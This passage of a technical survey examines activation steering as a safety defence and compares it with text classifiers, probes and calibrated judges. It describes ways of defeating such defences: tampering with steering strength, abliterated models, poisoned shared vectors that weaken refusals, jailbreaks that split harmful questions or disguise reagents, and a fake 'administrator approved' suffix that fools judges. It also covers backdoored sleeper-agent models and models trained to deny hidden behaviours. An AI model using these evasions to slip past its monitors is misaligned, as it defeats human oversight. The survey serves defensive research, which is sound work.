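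### What has to stay intact

A steering defence depends on six things staying unchanged after testing: the model's weights, the vector, the layer, the steering strength, the threshold (if the steering is conditional) and the serving code. An intruder can switch the defence off by setting the strength to zero, or reverse it by making the strength negative, without replacing the vector.

A steering vector's strength can also change which task it steers a model towards. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. Ordinary vectors may behave more predictably, but approving a vector file provides little assurance unless the approval also covers the strength and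 any other vectors in use.

Who can change each part depends on how people get access to the model.

| What must stay intact | Hosted model | Hosted model with customer fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider, and customers through their training data | Whoever runs the model |
| Vector | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs the model |
| Layer, strength and threshold | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs the model |
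| Serving code | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs the model |

Users of a hosted model can only send prompts and receive text, so tampering with the steering would take a dishonest employee or a break-in. This makes it about as hard as tampering with any other setting on the server.

Customer fine-tuning weakens this protection. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider's software adjusts the model's weights to fit them. The customer never touches the vector file but changes the model that determines the vector's effect. If the policy is meant to constrain that customer, the design fails the tamperproof requirement however well the provider guards its files.

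Anyone who runs downloaded weights can delete the line of code that adds the vector. Models without safeguards are in demand. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction, and some have millions of downloads. Steering can still help operators who want a better-behaved model, but it can't protect the public from operators who remove it. Hosted models share some of this risk, because a thief who copies the weights has no reason to copy the steering.

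### Why fine-tuning can move a direction

Let $d$ be the old honesty direction, $d'$ the honesty direction in the fine-tuned model, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Adding $\alpha d$ moves an activation by

$$\alpha\cos\theta \ \text{ along } d' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha\sin\theta \ \text{ at right angles to it}$$

With a cosine of 0.8, a push of 5 moves the activation 4 units towards honesty and 3 units sideways. The 4 units may be enough, but the sideways movement could affect something else, such as refusal.

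Conditional steering can fail after fine-tuning even if the direction stays the same. Suppose honest answers average 1 along the direction, dishonest ones average −1, and the code steers answers that score below 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1.5, honest answers average −0.5, so the code misclassifies most of them as dishonest and steers them needlessly.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first had the model imitate good answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, a form of preference training called ORPO, used pairs of better and worse answers. The training data were similar but not identical across methods.

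In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from the other methods'. Training with reasoning produced the most distinctive direction. Imitation and preference training produced more similar directions, but in Gemma-2-9B the cosine between them still fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers. At 0.72, a push along one direction moves an activation almost as far perpendicular to the other as along it.

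The best layers to steer also changed. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered each Gemma model at the five layers where its refusal direction was largest relative to its activations. These were layers 22 to 26 after reasoning training and layers 27 to 31 after imitation. Steering lowered the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points after reasoning training and by 8 points after imitation.

Steering also lowered accuracy more in some models than in others. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at strength 5 lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from 35.5 to 16.5 per cent after imitation, but only from 31.5 to 24.5 per cent after reasoning training. Gemma's accuracy stayed about the same under steering.

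These results probably overstate the effect of a routine update, because Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained each model separately from the base version, while an update usually starts from a model that already refuses. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined published snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, taken after successive stages of training. After the first stage taught the model to refuse, its refusal direction stayed closely aligned with the final one through all later stages.

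However, removing that direction reduced refusals much less after the first stage than after the later ones. An operator who checked only the angle between the old and new directions would have missed this difference.

Labunets also offers an explanation of where the refusal direction comes from. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with token $r$, the gradient favours moving the last activation roughly along

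$$w_r - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the list of weights that gives token $j$ its score and $p_j$ is the token's current probability. If nearly every refusal in the training data begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", the examples all favour much the same movement, and refusal becomes concentrated in a few directions. The variety of openings can be measured as

$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. This equals 1 if they all begin the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common.

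Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words across the refusals from 1 to 16. With more varied first words, refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction suppressed it less. Labunets did not test adding a direction, so the effect on a refusal vector is uncertain. But a developer who varies the wording of refusals, for security or style, may change the structure that an existing vector was built for.

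### Old vectors on updated models

Few researchers have tested whether a steering vector still works after the model it came from is updated. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) notes that steering studies typically extract a new direction for each model, so the question rarely comes up.

One direct test concerns mathematics rather than safety. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports what happened when researchers trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. It measures the result as

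$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{score with borrowed vectors} - \text{score with none}}{\text{score with own vectors} - \text{score with none}}$$

When steering vectors from instruction-tuned models were used on their three base models, they achieved 28 to 38 per cent of the gain from the base models' own vectors. An update would involve the reverse, using the older model's vector on the newer one, but the result suggests that a vector can lose most, but not all, of its effect.

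A second test, described in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), looked at steering that engineers had built into the weights, so that anyone who downloads the model also gets the steering. Later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit, yet in some cases the original behaviour largely came back, apparently because the model produced it in another way. A check could therefore confirm that the edit is still there even though it no longer works. The test was demanding because the fine-tuning could change every weight. The paper recommends steering at run time where possible, since engineers can then recompute the vector after fine-tuning.

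Steering directions found before fine-tuning may often remain usable afterward, because fine-tuning builds on what the model already has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a case study in which fine-tuning reused functions that individual neurons had acquired in pretraining.

### An honesty vector that still worked

The most encouraging evidence comes from Herbster and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics too. They then steered it with the honesty vector extracted from the original model. The table gives percentages.

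| | Honest answers on MASK | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuned, with target projection | 79.4 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with mirroring | 74.6 | 20.8 |

The vector worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model as on the model it came from, where the same two methods had scored 81.2 and 75.5 per cent on MASK. The broader misbehaviour was harder to correct. More than a fifth of answers were still misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning, so an operator who tracked only honesty would have wrongly thought the model fully repaired.

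Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The results are consistent with this, but also with a modest rotation, because a steering vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the rotated direction would still have 80 per cent of its length along that direction.

They also tested the vector on AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator discovered the behaviour in 42 to 44 per cent of cases without steering, and in 83 to 91 per cent when it could question a model steered with the old honesty vector. The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool had reached 35 to 39 per cent. Herbster and colleagues credit the improvement to their training examples and to steering only the activations that fall below the threshold.

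Auditing is an easier task for steering than enforcement, because the investigator can ask many questions and may need only one revealing answer. Repeated tries therefore help the defender rather than the attacker. AuditBench also measures whether the investigator discovers the behaviour, not whether steering stops it.

Both successes involve one base model and fairly narrow fine-tuning. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, but nobody trained them to resist this particular vector. A customer with access to a fine-tuning service might try to train a model to resist it.

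### Backdoors that steering could not switch off

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An operator who downloads a modified model from a stranger may reasonably worry that it contains one. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, without using the triggers.

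Earlier work by Anthropic gave some reason for optimism. It had built probes to detect when "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training, were about to misbehave. The probes came from generic pairs of examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. They separated cases where the model was about to misbehave from cases where it wasn't with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a bad case above a good one.

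Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from the same six questions, and it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an operator who knew the trigger could simply block it.

The sleeper-agent probes and the steering experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a direction that predicts misbehaviour doesn't necessarily cause it, so steering along that direction may not prevent the misbehaviour.

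Herbster and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which trait they wanted to restore, having examples of it from a trusted version of the model, and working with a much larger model. Harabor and colleagues had to counter a behaviour they weren't supposed to know anything about. The two results are therefore compatible, and an old honesty vector might get a model to admit to a backdoor even if no vector can remove it.

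### Vectors from other people

Operators don't always extract their own steering vectors. People share ready-made vectors for well-known models on Hugging Face, and the popular program llama.cpp can load a downloaded one with a single command-line option. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poisoned vector can have its advertised effect while also weakening the model's refusals.

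They tested a defence that removes the refusal component from the vector before use, as Li and colleagues did with trait vectors. The operator computes the refusal direction independently, from harmful and harmless prompts, on the model that will run the vector. Across eight combinations of model and declared purpose, this removed on average 82 per cent of the extra attack success that poisoning had caused. The vectors still served their declared purposes about as well as before, and the procedure made almost no difference to clean vectors, so operators can apply it to any vector they haven't made themselves.

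It also worked against a poisoner who tried to adapt. In the one combination tested, the poisoner had to keep the vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction and recovered only 3 per cent of the lost effect.

The remaining 18 per cent still matters, and the experiments covered only two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters. Aidakhmetov and colleagues removed the refusal component to undo damage that someone had deliberately placed there. The same operation helped Li and colleagues' ordinary trait vectors far less. It also doesn't fix harm unrelated to refusal, such as a loss of honesty. If fine-tuning moves the refusal direction, the operator has to recompute it, because removing the old one may leave part of the new one in place.

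### What signatures, access controls and tests can protect

Some of these risks are ordinary file security problems. An operator can hash every file in the defence and keep the server from starting if any hash differs from an approved list. The list should cover all six parts as a set, so that the server also rejects an approved vector paired with weights it hasn't been tested on. This would catch a corrupted file, as well as the more likely mistake of updating the model and forgetting to update the vector.

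An intruder who can edit the files may be able to edit the list too. A digital signature prevents this, because only someone with the private key can sign a new list. But a signature only shows who approved a vector, and the vector may still be bad. Recomputing a vector from its published examples confirms the arithmetic but doesn't rule out a problem in the examples. Signatures also can't stop someone who runs downloaded weights, since that person can delete the signature check along with the steering.

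Access controls can keep customers and most employees away from the vector and its settings. Requiring two people to approve each change makes it harder for one dishonest employee to do damage. Neither measure stops a fine-tuning customer from changing the weights, because that is the service the customer is paying for.

Only testing shows whether the steering still works. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* recommends that providers test each steered model's behaviour after fine-tuning. If the behaviour has worsened, they can extract a new vector, and Herbster and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the work. Middle layers worked best on both of their models, so engineers can skip the other layers. The same ranges of steering strength worked for every trait, and a small set of test prompts was enough to choose a layer.

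A provider that doesn't trust a customer may not be able to trust a new vector extracted from that customer's fine-tuned model. In Herbster and colleagues' method, the model writes the honest and dishonest answers that define the direction, so a customer who has fine-tuned the model has also influenced those answers and the activations behind them. The provider can keep the old vector, which comes from a trusted model but may no longer fit, or extract a new one that fits but depends on untrusted weights. Testing both is sensible, though a customer who can guess the tests could train the model to pass them.

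Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues advise testing any shared steering vector on hostile prompts as well as the harmless ones it was advertised for.

Backdoors are the hardest case, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks detection methods and reports that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass every test of its steering and still respond to a trigger phrase that only the customer knows.

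## Can anyone verify that steering works?

Anderson's panel required a checking mechanism small enough for people to analyse completely. The code that applies a steering vector is small, but "the steering works" can mean at least three things, and analysing the code can verify only one of them.

Suppose an operator uses capping to keep a model's honesty projection at 0 or above, and the model computes the activation (3, −2), where the second number is the honesty projection.

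| Claim | In the example | What someone has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The code made the intended change | The code replaced (3, −2) with (3, 0) | A few lines of code |
| The activations ended in the intended region | The honesty projection is still at least 0 at the layers that matter | The code and the model's response to the change |
| The behaviour obeys the policy | The answer contains no lie | The whole model, the sampling software and the definition of a lie |

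An engineer can check the steering code in an afternoon by recording activations before and after the edit and comparing them with a separate calculation. Programmers could also prove it correct for every input, as they do for some policy engines that check an agent's actions. With learned triggers, though, correct code gives little assurance by itself, because it reproduces any mistakes in what the triggers learned. Tran and colleagues describe barrier steering in 15 lines of pseudocode, but on Qwen2-1.5B those lines call four neural networks with 5.9 million parameters each.

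### What the barrier steering theorem guarantees

Barrier steering comes with a theorem about where activations go. It concerns the single function into which Tran and colleagues merge the learned functions $b_k$, one for each of $K$ constraints:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

$B$ is never higher than the lowest $b_k$, so an activation with $B(h) \ge 0$ satisfies every constraint. The constant $\kappa$ sets how closely $B$ follows the lowest one. As before, each corrected step $u$ has to meet the barrier condition:

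$$\nabla B(h)\cdot u + \alpha B(h) \ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ rises as the activation moves along $u$. If $B$ is negative, the step must raise it, and if $B$ is positive, the step may lower it only slowly. From this condition, Theorem 1 concludes that the activation $h'$ after the step satisfies

$$B(h') \ge e^{-\alpha} B(h)$$

The steering step keeps an activation inside the safe region if it starts there and moves it closer if it starts outside. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation at −2 moves to at least −1.21. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the main setting Tran and colleagues state, it is only guaranteed to reach −1.98. They acknowledge that an activation may still be outside the region after the step.

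The theorem also assumes that, at each step, the learned functions are smooth and the difference between two consecutive tokens' activations is a good local approximation of how the activation moves. Tran and colleagues ensure smoothness through their choice of network. They argue that the approximation is reasonable because similar ones have worked in diffusion models, another kind of generative model.

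This assumption matters because the software adds the step to the previous token's activation, while the condition evaluates $B$ at the current one. In the two-dimensional example with $\alpha = 0.5$, let the previous activation be (2, −3) and the current one (3, −2). The condition requires the second part of the step to be at least 1. The model's own step, (1, 1), already meets it, so the software changes nothing and the second part of the activation stays at −2. Under the theorem's inequality, it would have been at least −1.21. A jump this large violates the local assumption, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. But activations can differ a great deal from one token to the next, so an operator would have to measure how often the assumption holds.

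The theorem also applies equally to settings that perform very differently. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and merged them with different values of $\kappa$. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0.7 per cent at $\kappa = 0.03$ to 9 per cent at $\kappa = 5$, compared with 22.8 per cent without steering.

Part of the reason may be that a low $\kappa$ strengthens the push. Suppose that 13 barriers have a value of 5 and one has a value of −1. Then $B$ is about −1 at $\kappa = 5$ but about −259 at $\kappa = 0.01$, so the condition requires a change in $B$ about 259 times as large. The theorem holds at both settings, so an operator has to test them to learn which one produces fewer harmful answers.

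Tran and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit, that their guarantee covers the region the networks learned and extends to safety only if that region captures what people mean by safe. They don't expect it to do so in every case, because training data are finite and later layers can turn an activation that looks safe into unsafe text. The theorem applied equally to Gemma, where adaptive attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and to Llama, where they succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

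### Other guarantees about activations

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) offer a different kind of guarantee. They choose a target projection for each layer and correct the layer's activation in proportion to how far its projection is from the target. To plan the corrections, they approximate each layer by a linear function and use it to predict how a change at one layer will affect the next.

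Their theorem limits how far the projection can end up from its target. The limit is the sum of the initial error and the approximation error from each layer, after later layers have shrunk or enlarged them. If each layer halves the existing error and adds at most 0.1, the error settles at 0.2 or less. If each layer enlarged the error by 10 per cent, an initial error would grow about 45-fold over 40 layers, making the limit too loose to be useful.

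The limit depends on how far each layer departs from its linear approximation. Skifstad and colleagues estimated this departure on Gemma-2-2B by taking the largest value in a sample of runs, and the resulting limit held at every layer in 10 test runs. The largest departure over all prompts may be larger than the sampled one, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for a new prompt.

The method also performs well on average, cutting toxic continuations on Llama-3-8B from 5.1 to 0.1 per cent. But steering Qwen2.5-32B towards truthfulness lowered its MMLU score from 82.8 to 75.4 per cent, a side effect that the theorem doesn't cover. Skifstad and colleagues also used the method to jailbreak models. The theorem is equally valid there, because it concerns only whether a projection reaches its target.

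An earlier method, LiSeCo, projects activations into a region learned as safe. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), LiSeCo's guarantees are only local and don't cover stability over long texts.

### Checking the test that triggers steering

Some classifiers used in conditional steering are simple enough to analyse exactly. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that screen text for harmful content. Each is a transformer followed by the same formula that Herbster and colleagues use in their probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability.

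Kezins and colleagues collected the activations of 10,000 toxic statements and drew boxes around them. They then asked whether the classifier would flag every point in a box. Nobody has to search the box, because the lowest possible weighted sum occurs at one corner:

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper edges of the box along dimension $i$. For example, the weights might be 2 and −1, with $b = 0$ and a box that runs from 1 to 3 along the first dimension and from 0 to 4 along the second. A typical point such as (2, 1) scores 3, a probability of 95 per cent. The worst corner, (1, 4), scores −2, a probability of 12 per cent, so the box fails.

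Every configuration of boxes failed for all three classifiers tested. A box can include corners that no real prompt ever reaches, so these failures are weaker evidence than they appear. But empty corners don't explain every failure, because the classifiers also misclassified some of the toxic statements used to build the boxes, with scores as low as 0.002 to 0.07. Running the classifier on those statements reveals the same errors without any proof. The method would be more valuable if a box passed, since that would cover infinitely many activations at once.

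Even a box that passed the check would provide limited assurance. For the largest classifier, built from Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23 per cent of new toxic statements. The check also starts from the final activation, so it doesn't guarantee which activation the transformer will compute from a given text. An operator could apply the same check to a steering probe, with the same two limits.

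### Bounds on the text itself

Two recent methods address the model's output directly. *BEAVER* (2025) explores a model's possible responses to a given prompt and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response has some checkable property. If the explored responses that obey a rule have a total probability of 90 per cent and those that break it have 2 per cent, the chance of a violation is between 2 and 10 per cent. Exploring more responses narrows this range, and the user can stop at any time.

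*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also bounds the probability of harmful outputs, using a method close to steering. It computes a direction associated with harmful tokens and biases generation towards it, which makes rare harmful responses easier to find.

A steered model still assigns a probability to every response, so methods like these, which bound the probability that a response has some property, could in principle be applied to it. This would verify the model's behaviour, which theorems about activations don't do. But each bound applies to only one prompt, and an attacker can choose any prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. The result also depends on the check for the property, which is easy to write for a leaked account number and hard to write for a lie.

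*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists three alternatives for when full certification isn't feasible: probability bounds, certification of single components, and guarantees that hold under specified operating conditions. According to the paper, determining when guarantees about components extend to the complete system is an open research challenge. For steering, extending a guarantee this way would mean using a proof about activations to support a claim about text.

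### From tested settings to untested ones

Without a proof, an operator has to generalise from tests. If a refusal vector works at strengths of 2 and 4, it seems safe to assume it works at 3. If an honesty vector and a privacy vector each work alone, they seem likely to work together. Both inferences draw on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, moving further along a direction strengthens the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

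The vectors that Hewitt published in November 2026 are counterexamples to both parts. The four-task vector produced only one task, different at each strength, such as writing with negative sentiment, so increasing the strength does not mean getting more of the same behaviour. The sum of the pair of vectors steered towards an unrelated third task instead of combining the first two.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which adjusted their numbers until they had these effects, while most safety vectors are differences between average activations. Hewitt replies that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better and damage the text less, and that an average of activations is also odd in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hewitt also invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it precisely.

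The experiments prove that a vector can behave this way, but they don't show that ordinary vectors usually do, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Bigelow and colleagues also predicted behaviour well over a moderate range of strengths, using an equation in which the effect of steering grows smoothly with strength. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary vectors can rise and then fall as strength increases, and they call engineers' current ways of choosing the strength ad hoc. An operator can reasonably expect a strength of 3 to behave like 2 and 4, but has to test it before relying on it.

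This is awkward for methods such as AdaSteer and mirroring, which compute the size of each push as they run. The inputs also change, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that steering's effectiveness varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and can decline when prompts change in ordinary ways.

Auditors also can't currently confirm what a steering vector does by inspecting its contents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the intended concept's feature was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4 per cent of the time, no more often than chance would predict, for all four steering methods and all five layers tested in a small Gemma model. The autoencoder may partly explain this result, since its features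 are imperfect.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict from the model's internal state whether a steering attempt will succeed, before the model writes the full answer. A good predictor could warn an operator about prompts on which steering is likely to fail, but it would be another classifier with its own error rate.

### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose that an operator runs $n$ independent tests of a steered model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

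$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16 per cent. If the assistant handles 10,000 similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean ten failures daily. Verifying the earlier target of 1 violation in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 clean tests, which is expensive but possible if software can grade the answers.

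The tests have to be independent, and tests of language models often aren't. An operator might reach 3,000 tests by combining 100 jailbreak templates with 30 requests each. If the template alone determines whether a jailbreak succeeds, these amount to only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3 per cent. A grader that randomly misses half of all failures would double the bound.

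Test examples should also be separate from those used for tuning. Kezins and colleagues built a Llama classifier that caught all 100 harmful examples in its evaluation set, but they had used those same examples to choose its threshold. The classifier then missed some of the 10,000 statements used to build the boxes.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the tests. On Ministral-8B, barrier steering stopped all 80 plain harmful requests in the test set, 33 of which the unsteered model had fulfilled. If those 80 are a random sample of plain requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.7 per cent. Adaptive attacks on the same steered model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The two figures are consistent because they describe different sets of prompts, but an attacker chooses which kind to send.

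### A certificate for the judge

Conformal methods use a set of labelled examples to provide a guarantee for future ones. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains that these methods assume nothing about how the underlying model works. They require only that the labelled examples and the future cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

Ray applies the idea to a gate that blocks an agent's proposed action when a fallible classifier, the judge, scores it above a threshold. Let $H$ be the number of actions in an episode, such as one task for a user, and let $\delta$ be the highest acceptable share of episodes with a violation. Ray sets the threshold so that the judge misses at most $\delta/H$ of violations. On average, at most $\delta$ of episodes then contain a violation that gets past the gate, if the violations used for calibration are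 exchangeable with those in deployment.

For $H = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the judge may miss at most 0.25 per cent of violations. In the standard formula for this kind of calibration, a threshold that misses $k$ of $n$ known violations is acceptable if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \frac{\delta}{H}$$

Even with no misses, this takes at least 399 examples of violations. Ray also proves a version that avoids dividing by $H$, but it needs whole episodes as calibration examples.

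With too few examples, the only threshold that qualifies is one that blocks every action. In Ray's experiment, this happened to all 23 judges at $\delta = 0.05$, even with $H = 1$. The data contained 35 violations, and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time. With 17 or 18 examples, the left-hand side of the formula can't go below 5.3 per cent, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. At $\delta = 0.10$, the judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate requests.

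### Adding an attacker

An attacker breaks the exchangeability assumption by making violations look different from the calibration examples. Ray considers an attacker who can change what the judge reads, for instance by inserting a few words into a tool's output, without changing what the proposed action does. Let $\eta$ be the largest increase in the judge's miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. The share of unsafe episodes is then at most

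$$\min(1,\ \delta + H\eta)$$

With $H = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an $\eta$ of 0.01 raises the bound from 5 to 25 per cent. The bound reaches 100 per cent at an $\eta$ of 0.0475, so an $\eta$ of 0.2 leaves no guarantee. Some episodes may still be safe, but the certificate no longer rules out that all of them will be unsafe.

To measure how a simple attack changes the miss rate, Ray added one 16-token suffix claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 0.2 to 0.6 for 8 of 11 judges. For the other three, the data were consistent with no increase. A more effective suffix might raise the miss rate further, so these figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve at that threshold.

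An operator can restore the certificate by calibrating to a stricter target, $\delta/H - \eta$. In the example, this works only if $\eta$ is below 0.0025, and the operator has to prove that no permitted change to the text causes an increase larger than $\eta$. Attack experiments can't prove this, because they measure only the increases that the tested attacks cause.

### What this means for a steering trigger

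Ray's judges were language models and dedicated classifiers that scored text and did no steering. The results are relevant to conditional steering because its trigger is also a classifier that can make mistakes. An operator could calibrate that trigger on known harmful prompts and get a similar certificate for its misses, with the same weakness to attackers.

The certificate would cover less for steering than for a gate, because a steered model still writes an answer after the trigger flags a request. Suppose the trigger misses 0.25 per cent of harmful requests and steering fails on 5 per cent of those the trigger catches. About 5 per cent of harmful requests would then succeed, almost all of them because of steering failures, which the certificate does not cover.

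Intervening also changes the data that follows. In 389 paired runs of one of Ray's gates, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it, because blocking one action changed what the agent tried next. Steering can have the same effect within a single answer. Once it alters one token's activation, later tokens draw on the altered version, so a trigger calibrated on unsteered text soon receives activations unlike its calibration examples. An operator would have to calibrate the trigger with steering running, and again after changing the steering strength.

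Ray proposes that developers of guardrails report the miss and false-alarm rates at the threshold they use, the population used for any calibration, the size of attack any certificate covers, and whether intervening changes later behaviour. The operator of a steered model could publish the same information, along with the exact weights, vector, layer and strength tested. Customers could then tell whether a failure rate of 0.1 per cent applies to ordinary users or to people trying to break the system.

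## How does steering compare with filters that read text or activations?

Conditional steering changes an answer when its trigger fires, whereas a filter can stop the answer. Some filters are separate models that read the text of a conversation, and others are probes that read the protected model's activations. In both cases, software blocks the exchange or sends it for review if the filter's score exceeds a threshold.

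### Classifiers that read text

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen. An input classifier reads the prompt and scores it for harmfulness. If the score is low, the model starts to reply, and an output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it. If that score crosses a set threshold, the software stops the reply and can store the text, the score and the time.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on synthetic conversations, which are based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past an earlier version. An attacker could split a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments, scatter them through a computer program, and have the model reassemble the question. An attacker could also tell the model to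 call reagents "food flavorings", which fooled an output classifier that had no access to the prompt.

To address this, they used an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. It needed more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a probe does the first screening. The table gives compute relative to the earlier version. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

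| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system, a filter that covers a few kinds of weapon, flagged one query in 2,000 during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. CAST wrongly refused 2.4 per cent of harmless requests in its own tests, but it covered 45 categories of harm.

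The differences in robustness are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The figures also can't be compared with barrier steering's attack success rates, because an attack that fully answered three questions wouldn't count as a vulnerability. Still, the last system withstood about 1,700 hours of work by people trying to break it, and none of the steering methods above has been tested on that scale.

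Experts outside the bounty programme did better than its participants. Using automated tools and a lot of effort, they found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the version with two classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at breaking its weapons classifiers as all its bug-bounty participants combined.

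Evading a text classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions right. Under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer, it got 49 and 32 per cent right.

Cunningham and colleagues say that OpenAI's filter also has two tiers, but that its first tier detects high-risk topics such as biology rather than attempted jailbreaks.

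### Probes on production models

A probe needs little compute because it reads activations the protected model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, their probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier made different enough mistakes. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and about one in 110 of those ended in a refusal.

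Google and OpenAI have published probe designs too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often detect dangerous exchanges earlier than text classifiers do.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the model developer Reflection AI, compares a filter that reads activations with one that reads text. The activation filter is a probe with about 350,000 parameters that scores every token for signs of criminal hacking. It carries a running summary from token to token, so the score for a command can reflect a much earlier request. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, mostly from long agent sessions. The text filter is Kimi K3, a general-purpose model prompted to judge the text. The researchers set both filters to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions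 in a validation set.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
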